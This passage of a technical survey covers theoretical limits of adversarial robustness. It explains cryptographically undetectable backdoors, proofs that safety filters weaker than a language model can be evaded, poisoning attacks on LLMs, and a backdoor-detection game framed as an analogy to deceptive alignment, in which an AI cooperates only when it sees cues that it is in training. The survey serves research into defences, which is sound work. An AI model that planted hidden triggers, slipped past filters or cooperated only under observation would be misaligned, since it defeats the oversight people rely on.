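Suppose one class consists of random 200-bit strings, and the other of 200-bit strings that the generator produced from 100 random bits. The generator can output at most 2^100 of the 2^200 strings, so a random string is almost never close to an output. Consider the rule that answers "generated" for any string within 10 bit flips of an output. Even if an attacker flips 10 bits of every string, this rule is right on all generated strings and wrong on fewer than one in 500 random ones. A robust rule therefore exists, but no efficient rule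 does appreciably better than guessing. The original list of four possibilities did not include this one.

Some generators have a trapdoor, a secret that makes their outputs easy to recognise. Bubeck and colleagues used one whose secret is the two prime factors of a large number. An efficient classifier exists because the factors can be built into it. But an efficient learner cannot find such a classifier from examples unless it can solve a problem about square numbers that cryptographers believe to be hard. As before, adding a fragile coordinate that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

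Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out a gap in this construction. The trapdoor lets the classifier recognise exact outputs but not repair altered ones, so it has to try every possible correction. For 10 flips in a string of 200 bits, that is about 2 × 10^16 attempts. The classifier is efficient only if the attacker is limited to a small, fixed number of flips.

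Degwekar and colleagues used error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a receiver can undo errors, to build a task whose efficient robust rule tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. The only assumption needed to show that a robust rule is hard to learn for this task is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography already depends on that assumption. In another of their tasks, based on a different assumption, an efficient learner can learn to generate new examples of both classes but cannot learn to classify them robustly.

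Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that any task with an efficient robust rule that is hard to learn can be turned into a one-way function and, if the task has some further natural properties, into a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if ordinary image classification yielded cryptography. They suggest, optimistically, that when a natural task has a robust rule, an efficient way to learn it probably exists but researchers have yet to find it.

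This argument is reasonable, but it covers only a strong kind of hardness, in which a single efficient attacker defeats every rule that an efficient learner could produce. In practice, an attacker can tailor the attack to each model. A task might be hard for defenders in this weaker sense, where each model may need a different attack, without producing any cryptography. Also, a polynomial-time algorithm can still be far too slow to run.

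### Hardness can also restrain the attacker

Robust error counts every input that has a harmful alteration, whether or not anyone could find it. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, replaced this measure with the defender's risk in a game. The defender trains a model and draws a random input. The attacker may query the model, then must submit a permitted alteration of that input that the model gets wrong. If attackers must be computationally efficient, the defender's risk can be much lower than the robust error.

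Garg and colleagues start with any classifier that is accurate but fragile. Suppose it is wrong on 2% of random inputs, and 60% of inputs have an error nearby. They attach a short digital signature to each input. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The new classifier checks the signature, rejects the input if the check fails, and otherwise classifies it as before.

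An attacker who changes the input now needs a valid signature for the changed version. With unlimited computing power, the attacker can try every possible signature until one passes, so the attack still succeeds on about 60% of inputs. An efficient attacker cannot forge signatures, so the risk stays at about 2%.

A learner normally receives only labelled examples, so it has no public key to check against. Garg and colleagues therefore give every example its own pair of keys and include the public key in the input. An attacker might try to replace this key with one whose secret key the attacker knows. Garg and colleagues prevent this by encoding the public key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing it would take more changes than the attacker is allowed.

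The classifier in this example can refuse to answer. Garg and colleagues also built a two-label task for a classifier that must always answer, as one reading road signs might have to. Attackers with limited computing power almost never fool this classifier, while those with unlimited computing power reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing.

In practice, a signature only shows where an input came from. A camera could sign its photographs to protect them on the way to a classifier, but it would also sign a photograph of a road sign that someone had covered in stickers. Signatures don't help when the attacker is the input's legitimate author, such as a chatbot's user.

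Garg and colleagues proved that this kind of protection requires some computational hardness. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones on data that an efficient program can generate, then that program can be adapted to produce puzzles that almost always have solutions, but ones that no efficient algorithm can find. However, hardness doesn't help on every distribution. They cite an earlier proof that when an input consists of independent parts and the attacker may replace some of them, an efficient attacker can find the small alterations that concentration of measure guarantees exist.

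### Robust rules for Gaussian data

The tasks that are hard for defenders all have carefully hidden structure. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) showed that the difficulty largely disappears when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in *d* dimensions.

They measure robustness by boundary volume, the probability that a random input lies within distance *r* of a point where the classifier gives a different answer. This is the measure that ignores the true label, on which both of the sensor's cut-offs scored 0.10. A classifier's robust error is at most its ordinary error plus its boundary volume, so keeping both small keeps the robust error small.

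Lange and colleagues compare their learner with the most accurate rule whose boundary volume is at most *Kr* at every distance *r*, for a chosen *K*. A flat boundary through the centre of a Gaussian has a boundary volume of about 0.8*r*, so *K* = 1 is large enough to include it. More complicated shapes need a larger *K*. For a region enclosed by *m* flat boundaries, *K* grows only as √(log *m*), while for arbitrary convex regions in *d* dimensions it can grow as *d*^(1/4).

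An older method for ordinary learning fits a polynomial to the 0/1 labels and predicts 1 wherever the polynomial exceeds a threshold. The resulting classifier can be accurate without being robust. For example, the product of 100 coordinates is a polynomial that changes sign whenever one of them crosses zero. At *r* = 0.1, more than 99.9% of Gaussian inputs lie within distance *r* of a sign change.

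Suppose the polynomial takes values between 0.30 and 0.42 within distance *r* of an input. If the learner picks its threshold at random between 0 and 1, there is a 0.12 probability that the threshold falls in that range, and only then can the answer change within distance *r*. So a polynomial that varies little around most inputs gives a small boundary volume. An obvious plan is to fit the polynomial while penalising the gap between its largest and smallest nearby values, which would be an exact version of adversarial training.

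But finding the largest nearby value is NP-hard. An efficient method that always worked would also solve thousands of famous problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. One of these is to find the largest group of people in a crowd who all know one another. It becomes a question about polynomials if we assign each person *i* a variable *x*ᵢ and add up *x*ᵢ²*x*ⱼ² over all pairs who know each other. The largest value of this polynomial within distance 1 of the origin is ½(1 − 1/*s*), where *s* is the size of the largest such group. A maximum of 1/3 means that the group has three members, and 3/8 means four.

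Lange and colleagues avoid the search by learning bounds on the nearby values along with the polynomial. (They credit the idea to GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model made by OpenAI.) They fit a polynomial *Q*(*x*, *a*) with one extra coordinate, *a*, which stands for a distance. *Q*(*x*, 0) is the prediction at *x*, *Q*(*x*, *r*) should be at least as large as every prediction within distance *r* of *x*, and *Q*(*x*, −*r*) should be at least as small. The training data contain no information about these bounds. What makes them valid is a self-consistency condition on the slopes of *Q*:

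‖∇ₓ*Q*(*x*, *a*)‖ ≤ ∂*Q*(*x*, *a*)/∂*a*.

The left side is the fastest rate at which *Q* can change as *x* moves in any direction, and the right side is the rate at which *Q* rises with *a*. Along the straight line from (*x*, *r*) to (*z*, 0), where *z* is any point within distance *r* of *x*, *a* falls at least as fast as *x* moves. Moving towards *z* may raise *Q*, but the fall in *a* lowers it by at least as much, so *Q*(*z*, 0) cannot exceed *Q*(*x*, *r*). A similar path from (*x*, −*r*) shows that *Q*(*z*, 0) cannot be below *Q*(*x*, −*r*).

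The condition involves only the slopes at each point, so checking it requires no search for the worst nearby input. It is also convex: any weighted average of two polynomials that satisfy it also satisfies it, so standard optimisation methods can find the best one. The bounds may be loose, but Lange and colleagues proved that they are tight enough on average for some accurate polynomial. The algorithm allows very small violations of the condition and then smooths the polynomial with Gaussian noise. The bounds then hold, with a little slack, around all but a small fraction of inputs.

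The learned classifier has a boundary volume of at most a constant times *Kr*, and an ordinary error within ε of the best rule in the comparison. The running time is

*d*^Õ(*K*²/ε² + *K*⁴*r*²/ε⁴),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. The exponent comes from the degree of the polynomial, since a polynomial of degree *k* in *d* variables has roughly *d*^*k* coefficients. When *Kr* is no larger than about ε, the second term is no larger than the first, and the running time is about *d*^(*K*²/ε²). Up to logarithms in the exponent, this matches the best known general method for ordinary learning on the same data.

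The computation required is still enormous. For *K* = 1, ε = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, it is 3072^100, or about 10^349 steps, ignoring the hidden factors. Lower bounds show that ordinary learning by statistical queries takes about as long in the worst case, so robustness is not the cause.

The result depends just as much on the assumption about the data. Lange and colleagues extend the result to some related distributions if an unproved approximation property holds. They also show that without any assumption about the distribution, learning the whole class can take exponentially many examples. Their theorem doesn't contradict the hardness of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn's task, because its inputs resemble Gaussian noise in most respects but differ from it in the directions that matter for learning the task.

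### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers of language models often add a filter, a separate program that reads each prompt or answer and blocks the harmful ones. It runs on every request, so it usually has to use much less computing power than the model.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that no such filter can be reliable for every possible model. Their main theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors. Take any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. Then there are a language model and a source of adversarial prompts such that

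- the adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful output, and
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent prompts.

They proved versions for other kinds of filter as well.

| What the filter checks | Filters covered | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts | All efficient filters | One-way functions exist, and the model shares a secret key with the attacker |
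| Prompts | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption exists, and the model has its own public key |
| Answers | All efficient filters, even ones slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist, and harm is itself hard to recognise |

Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. It applies to the kinds of edit that some watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) can survive.

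None of these theorems covers filters that inspect the model's internal workings, or safety training that changes the model itself. The main theorem also doesn't cover prompt filters that use as much computation as the model, and the versions that do assume a model built to help the attacker. Ball and colleagues see little point in a prompt filter as powerful as the model, because its owner would have to make sure the filter itself was safe, and might as well use it in place of the model.

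Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. This goes further than the theorems, which prove only that some models defeat such filters. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform. That is a good reason not to assume that a filter will work for an untrusted model. But a developer who trained a model in the usual way has no particular reason to think it behaves like the one in the proof.

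### Filters that rewrite prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied wrappers, which rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. Their proof, which they checked by computer, needs no cryptography. They assume that each prompt has a danger score that varies continuously, that the space of prompts is connected, and that it contains prompts on both sides of a safety threshold. No wrapper can then have all three of these properties:

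1. It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
2. It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
3. It brings every prompt strictly below the threshold.

The reason is clear when prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1, a prompt's danger score is its position, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper leaves every point below 0.5 unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, so its output there is not strictly below the threshold.

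In this example the failure is harmless. A wrapper that moves every point above 0.5 back to 0.5 never lets a higher score through, and the designer can choose a threshold at which the model's output does no damage. Bhatt and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, in which a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold, but it applies only if the danger score rises much faster near the boundary than the wrapper can lower it. In the example on the line, the score would have to rise more than twice as fast as it does for the theorem to apply.

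Text is also not continuous, since changing one word can completely change the meaning of a request. For a finite set of prompts, they prove only that a wrapper with the second and third properties must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. A working wrapper can do this by replacing every dangerous prompt with the same harmless sentence.

Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover several defences, including safety training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists and other classifiers with sharp cut-offs, filters on the model's answers, human review, and systems that may reject a prompt. The trilemma therefore does not apply to a filter that blocks prompts.

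### Filters that choose among answers

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, consider a filter that may query the model at most *q* times per prompt before selecting an answer. They assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but never impossible, and that some prompts can still lead to harmful answers. They conclude that, whichever such filter the defender uses, the rate of harmful answers stays above some positive number that depends on *q*.

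How much this matters depends on the size of that number. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 10% of the time, and a filter that recognises harm perfectly has to pass on one of *q* independent answers. The filter fails only if all *q* are harmful, and the chance of that is one in 10,000 with four answers and one in 10^16 with 16. Dutt and colleagues measured much higher rates in experiments, but their filters and harm labels relied heavily on keywords. The assumption about training is also very weak, because a standard language model gives every possible text some probability, however small.

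The limit also depends on the filter having to pass on one of the model's answers. If the filter can decline instead, it can block every harmful answer by recognising harm perfectly or, if it can't recognise harm at all, by declining every request. Dutt and colleagues do not claim that alignment is impossible or that existing systems are bound to be unsafe.

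## Can a defender detect attacks that look like ordinary inputs?

A defender can sometimes detect attacks that look like ordinary inputs, but every guarantee relies on something the attacker does not control, such as the choice of input, the true labels or the training process. The clearest results concern backdoors, which are hidden changes to a model that make it misbehave on a secret trigger input. A backdoored model is an extreme case of the models that defeat filters, because its maker designed it to be exploited by an attacker.

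### Inspecting the model

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company could build in a backdoor that turns any rejection into an approval when the applicant changes the last few digits of the requested amount in a certain way, and then charge applicants to use it. Checking the model's accuracy on past applications won't reveal the backdoor, because applications with the right changes almost never turn up by chance.

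Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that much more thorough inspections can fail too.

- The company can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient algorithm, if it can only query the original and the altered version, finds even one input on which they differ. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- For some simple training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer, an efficient inspector cannot recognise the backdoor even with all the model's parameters and the training data. The company runs the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as some concerning lattices, are hard.

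Undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certifying robustness. If a training method always produces perfectly robust models, and there is an undetectable backdoor for that method, then every input to the backdoored model has an adversarial alteration, but any efficient test that accepts the honestly trained models will almost always accept the backdoored one too.

This helps the company, but not necessarily other attackers. Someone who can only query the model and lacks the secret key cannot find the triggers either. The 2022 paper did not prove this for attackers who have the model's parameters. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for one of the 2022 paper's constructions, an efficient attacker without the key can produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

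Even inspectors with unlimited computing power cannot reliably detect their own backdoor. It applies to networks whose first layer compresses the input with fixed random weights, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The company holds a secret list of numbers that it can add to any input to make a quite different input with almost the same output. If the first layer compresses a million numbers to 100, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, any test flags backdoored and honest networks at rates that differ by at most about one percentage point, because honest networks of this kind have such pairs of inputs too. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find these pairs, but the company can make them with its secret list.

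*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend this research to pre-trained image classifiers.

### Judging one input at a time

If the bank can recognise a doctored application when one arrives, it does not need to know whether its model has a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* as a game in which a class of rules and a small number ε are fixed in advance.

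1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a data distribution and an original rule *f* from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger *t* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees *t* and chooses a backdoored rule *g* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on *t*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input, or *g* with *t*. The defender sees the complete rule and can label as many random inputs with it as needed, then accepts or rejects the input.

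The defender wins if it accepts the random input or rejects the trigger, or if the attacker's *g* breaks the rules. A defender that guesses wins half of all games.

If the class contains only thresholds, the attacker can use few triggers. In the sensor example, suppose *f* has its cut-off at 0.50 and ε is 0.01. To change the answer at a reading of 0.30, the attacker would have to move the cut-off there, which changes the answer on 20% of readings. Only triggers within 0.01 of the cut-off are usable, and a randomly drawn trigger falls in that range 2% of the time. Even a defender who accepts everything wins 99% of games.

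In a richer class, the attacker may be able to change one answer and leave all the others alone. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best winning probability a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where *d* is the VC dimension of the class and Θ(*d*ε) stands for a quantity between two constant multiples of *d*ε. The limit on the defender comes from a set of *d* points that the class can label in every possible way. If the attacker picks one of these labellings at random as *f*, changing the answer at *t* gives another random labelling, which looks no more suspicious than the first.

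The defence that achieves this rate estimates what *f* would have answered. The defender labels a random sample with the received rule, and a learning method predicts the label of the suspicious input from that sample alone. If the prediction differs from the rule's actual answer, that suggests a backdoor. Larger samples give better predictions but are also more likely to include inputs on which *g* differs from *f*. Christiano and colleagues therefore limit each sample to about 1/(5ε) inputs, repeat the procedure with fresh samples, and reject the input if most predictions disagree with the rule.

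If the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs. The chance that a sample includes an altered answer is at most 200,000 × 0.000001 = 0.2. On an unaltered sample, the learning method's error rate is at most 100/200,000, or 0.05%.

- The vote wrongly rejects a random input only if at least half of the predictions are wrong. With an average error of 0.05%, that can happen on at most 0.1% of inputs.
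- With a few thousand votes, altered samples almost never spoil as many as a quarter of them. To miss the trigger, the learning method must then get at least another quarter wrong by itself, which happens at most 0.2% of the time.

The average of the two is 0.15%, so the defender wins at least 99.85% of games. No defender can guarantee more than 99.995%. If ε were 1% instead, the attacker could limit every defender to at most 50.5%.

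A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because when the attacker changes fewer answers, the defender can collect a larger sample that contains none of the changed answers. But large neural networks have very high VC dimensions. With a VC dimension of a billion, this guarantee is better than guessing only if ε is below about one in 30 billion. A trigger as long as a password could easily be that rare, but the defender would then need billions of labelled inputs for each vote.

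### Why the trigger must be random

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and each rule in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others. If the attacker could choose both rules after seeing *t*, they could choose an *f* that answers 1 on *t* and a *g* that answers 1 on some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor from *f*. Whichever pair the defender received, the input would be random and essentially unrelated to where the rule answers 1. No method could do better than guess, even though the VC dimension is only 1 and the two rules differ on just two inputs.

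The order of moves prevents this. The attacker must choose *f* before the trigger is drawn at random. The trigger is almost always an input on which *f* outputs 0, so *g* must output 1 on it. A defender who rejects every input with output 1 wins 99.9% of games.

Assuming that the trigger is random greatly favours the defender. The assumption is reasonable if a corrupt company has to serve whichever applicant pays, but not if the company can choose the applicant. However, the attacker chooses the data distribution and sees the trigger before building *g*.

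Christiano and colleagues are interested in the game because it is analogous to deceptive alignment, a possible failure in which an AI system cooperates when it sees cues that it is in training and stops cooperating when those cues are missing. They acknowledge that the analogy fails on this point, because nobody draws the trigger at random in deceptive alignment. They also doubt that relearning the rule would help, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive system.

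### When detection takes too much computation

The voting defence uses a learning method that takes exponential time in general. The defence has an efficient version for any class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn, but Christiano and colleagues prove that it has none for the class of all rules that polynomial-size logic circuits can compute, which covers practically every efficient program.

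The proof assumes that two cryptographic tools exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs so that, if two programs behave the same way, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. A puncturable pseudorandom function produces outputs that look random to anyone without its key. Whoever holds the key can also make a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except at one point and reveals nothing about the output there.

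The attacker publishes an obfuscated version of this function as *f*. After seeing *t*, the attacker punctures the key at *t*, writes the wrong answer for *t* into the program, and obfuscates the result to get *g*.

An efficient defender can do little better than guess whether it has *g* with its trigger or *f* with a random input. This can be shown using a third program that uses the punctured key but contains the right answer for *t*. The third program behaves exactly like *f*, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from *g* only in the answer at *t*, and the punctured key does not help anyone tell the right answer from the wrong one.

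For inputs of 100 bits, *g* differs from *f* on one input in 2^100. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost certainly win, because the VC dimension of these circuits is tiny compared with 2^100. The attacker's advantage therefore comes entirely from limits on the defender's computing power. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program, but find it more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. A defender with the original key could easily spot the trigger, so knowing how a model was produced may be enough to restore the defence.

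Sometimes the defender can exploit the way a rule reaches its answer. In a decision tree, each input follows a path of yes-or-no questions about single bits to a "leaf" that holds the answer. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and ε is below one in 10 billion. The defender rejects any input that reaches its leaf after 17 or more questions. Each such leaf receives at most one input in 2^17, so the defender rejects fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. The trigger reaches one leaf in *f* and one in *g*, and the two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. Such inputs must be rarer than ε, so the two paths together must contain at least 34 questions. The path in *f* almost always has fewer than 17, so the path in *g* is almost always long enough for the defender to reject the trigger. This defence takes no longer than running the tree once, and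 is faster than any method that has to learn the tree.

### Three possibilities for every task

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose the inputs but fixes the learning task in advance. It proves that every learnable task allows at least one of the following, where η is the ordinary error a learner can reach.

- **Watermark.** The owner of a model uses a backdoor to show that someone has copied it. The owner prepares a batch of questions that look like ordinary inputs. Anyone who relies on the copied model gets more than a fraction 2η wrong, while someone who trained a model independently could do better.
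- **Adversarial defence.** The defender trains an accurate model and shows it to the attacker, who replies with a batch of inputs. The defender must either get at most a fraction 7η wrong or raise an alarm, and must not raise alarms about ordinary batches.
- **Transferable attack.** The attacker sends a batch without seeing any model. Every defender with the given computing budget gets more than a fraction 2η wrong and cannot tell the batch from ordinary inputs.

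The computing budgets depend on *S*, the size of the circuit needed to learn the task.

| What exists | Budget of the side that succeeds | Budget of the side it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | *S* | somewhat less than √*S* |
| Adversarial defence | about *S* | somewhat less than √*S* |
| Transferable attack | *S* | *S* |

The proof sets up a game between an owner who plants a watermark and a copier who tries to remove it. Each side has finitely many circuits to choose from, so the game has an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. If the copier does well at equilibrium, a defender can run the copier's strategy on each incoming batch and raise an alarm if the strategy detects a watermark or if its answers often differ from those of the defender's own model. If the owner does well, the owner's questions defeat anyone who relies on the copied model. These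 questions are a watermark if an independently trained model can answer them, and a transferable attack if no model within the budget can.

For tasks of bounded VC dimension, Głuch and colleagues show that a defender with enough computing power has a defence against every attacker, even one with unlimited computing power, which rules out transferable attacks on such defenders. However, all these guarantees concern average error over a batch. If η is 1% and a batch contains 1,000 inputs, the defence can let through 70 wrong answers without an alarm and still count as successful. That might be acceptable for sorting photographs, but it doesn't protect against an attack that needs only one wrong answer to do damage.

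As a rule of thumb, the square root in the table means that against an attacker with a budget of *T*, a defender with a budget of about *T*² can build a defence whenever one exists under the theorem's assumptions. A defender facing an attacker who can perform a billion operations might therefore need a billion billion. Głuch and colleagues construct a task where a smaller budget fails, but the theorem does not show that the defender always needs this much.

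In that task, the inputs are points on a circle, and the label depends on which side of a hidden line through the centre a point lies. Half of the inputs arrive in plain form. The other half arrive under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on data without being able to read them. With about 1,000 examples, an attacker can locate the line to within about 0.1% error. The attacker then picks points very close to the estimated line, encrypts them and mixes them with ordinary plain points. A defender could easily notice that too many plain points lay near the line, but all encrypted points look alike. To answer the attacker's points correctly, the defender has to know the line much more precisely, which takes on the order of a million examples, the square of the attacker's number. (Encrypted inputs have many valid encrypted answers, so this task falls slightly outside the setting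 of the three-way theorem.)

Głuch and colleagues prove that every task with a transferable attack provides a basic ingredient of cryptography: two sources of data that are very different but that no algorithm with the defender's resources can tell apart. Degwekar and colleagues found a similar connection to cryptography for tasks that are hard to learn robustly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

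A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues considered several ways to do this. The company could prove that it ran the agreed training method with properly random numbers, but that works only if the bank is buying computing power and not expertise. The bank could train the model a little further, but the paper's signature-based backdoors survive this. The bank could also add random noise to each input and average the answers, but it would need to know how much a trigger changes an input.

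Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a method with firmer guarantees for some tasks. They compare it to handwashing, which removes germs without detecting them. Suppose the correct answer is a number that depends linearly on the input, and the model is nearly right on most inputs but may be badly wrong on a few that an attacker chose. For a suspicious input, the defender picks two other points on a straight line through it and runs the model on those. If points 2 and 4 units away in the same direction get the values 14 and 18, the value at the suspicious input should be 10. The defender never runs the model on the suspicious input itself, so the model's output there doesn't matter. The defender repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median of the results.

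The attacker cannot prepare for these queries because each point the defender picks is, taken alone, distributed like an ordinary random input. Averaging over noisy copies of an input doesn't give this protection, since an attacker can corrupt a whole neighbourhood around a chosen input without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy.

The method needs no correctly labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the dimension *n*. But extending a line to a distant point magnifies small errors. The basic guarantee allows errors to grow by a factor of 20*n*, so in 100 dimensions, a model accurate to within 0.001 on most inputs may yield answers off by 2. If the noise in the true labels is harmless and the defender has some correctly labelled examples, a refined version reduces this growth and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer in either direction.

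Goldwasser and colleagues also study rules on strings of bits that are weighted sums of parity rules, with no very small weights. Shallow decision trees are an example. The defender can use any sufficiently accurate model, whatever its backdoor, to find which parity rules are in the sum. The defender then estimates the weights from fresh, correctly labelled data. Because only the list of parity rules comes from the model, the backdoor cannot affect the result.

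These results and the detection games make different assumptions about what each side controls.

| | Who chooses the data distribution? | Who chooses the attacked input? | What must the defender achieve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | The attacker | Chance | Recognise the trigger |
| Głuch and colleagues, defence | The task | The attacker | Low average error or an alarm |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 | Nature | The attacker | An answer close to a clean model's |

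In the last row, the defender does not have to trust the model, and can check its ordinary accuracy with a few labelled examples. The method relies on the true labels following a suitable pattern, which the attacker cannot change. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no such method works for every distribution, but they regard their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. Lange and colleagues describe another recent approach, "testable sanitization", in which an algorithm either rejects a supposedly robust classifier or returns a cleaned version. It works for any data distribution, but the guaranteed robustness distance shrinks by a factor of √*n*, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

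### Backdoors installed through training data

The makers of undetectable backdoors control the model's parameters or the random numbers used in training. Many real attackers could only add examples to the training data, which is called poisoning. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that these attackers are much weaker.

A backdoor may respond to an unlimited number of triggers, such as all sentences in a certain style, so blocking known triggers one by one does not help. The defender needs to know the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. An attacker would like this rule to work like a digital signature, so that the attacker can produce new triggers but nobody else can work it out.

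Kaneko argues against this. If training on 10,000 labelled examples installs the rule in a model, then the training procedure is an efficient way to learn the rule from 10,000 examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it by training either. A secret key makes no difference, because it can influence the model only through the labels.

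Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. With an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models told new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. With a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and a sequence was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both sides' accuracy stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples. The two sides were also nearly equal in accuracy on three published attacks, based on sentence structure, style and word statistics.

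The theorem assumes that the defender knows the training procedure, has full access to the model, and holds a representative set of labelled triggers. It also assumes that the poisoned examples come from the same distribution as the triggers the attacker uses later, which excludes examples specially optimised to carry a secret. A defender who has never seen a trigger cannot use the argument directly, and Kaneko states that access to the model does not by itself provide representative triggers.

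In one experiment, a trigger was any text that contained all of a set of secret strings, and the defender had to find likely triggers by analysing the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this analysis worked as well as having the attacker's own labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

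## What does a defender gain by abstaining or by narrowing the task?

A defender can keep errors rare on any kind of input, including attacks that no detector would recognise, by letting the learner abstain. This requires more data than ordinary learning, and the learner will reject some legitimate inputs. Narrowing the task can rule out some failures completely, but only those that someone can define exactly. Nobody has exactly defined a harmful answer from a general-purpose chatbot, so neither approach solves that problem.

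### Why a learner that must answer can be wrong

Suppose a reading has label 1 if it lies inside some unknown interval and label 0 otherwise. All the training readings fall between 0 and 0.5, and those above 0.3 have label 1. The interval starts near 0.3, but it could end anywhere from 0.5 upwards. An attacker submits a reading of 0.8. Some intervals that fit the data contain 0.8 and others do not, so either answer the learner gives may be wrong. If it is wrong and the attacker keeps submitting 0.8, the error rate is 100%. More training readings between 0 and 0.5 would not help.

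Learning is difficult here because the attacker's inputs don't follow the training distribution. In the no-free-lunch theorems, the problem was that the class was too rich, but intervals have a VC dimension of only 2.

A learner that may abstain can refuse to label any reading that is above the highest training reading or in the small gap around 0.3 where the labels change. The training data determine all the other labels, so this learner is never wrong, and it refuses very few ordinary readings.

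A learner that refuses every reading whose label the data leave open will sometimes refuse all new readings. Suppose 1,000 training readings all have label 0. The interval of readings labelled 1 could then lie in any of the 1,001 gaps between or beside them, so the data don't determine the label of any new reading, and a learner that insisted on certainty would refuse them all. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that this can happen even when nobody is attacking.

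### Looking at the test inputs before refusing

In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues solved this problem by letting the learner see a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to refuse. Suppose the batch in the example has 1,000 readings. The learner refuses all readings in any gap that holds more than 20 of them and answers 0 to the rest. The true interval contains no training reading, so it fits inside a single gap, and the learner makes at most 20 mistakes. If all 1,000 readings are ordinary, the chance that any gap holds more than 20 is below one in 2,000, so the rule would almost never refuse honest users' readings. If an attacker repeats one bad reading 500 times, its gap holds more than 20 readings and the learner refuses every copy.

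Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension, provided that some rule in the class is always right.

1. Rejectron picks a rule *h* that makes no errors on the training examples.
2. The attacker, who knows *h*, the training data and the algorithm, replaces as many of the test inputs as they like.
3. Rejectron looks for another rule in the class that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, not counting those already refused. If it finds one, it refuses every input on which the two rules disagree.
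4. It repeats the third step until no such rule is left, then answers the remaining inputs with *h*.

Errors are rare because the true rule is a candidate in the third step. It agrees with *h* on the training examples, so if *h* were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining inputs, Rejectron would not have stopped.

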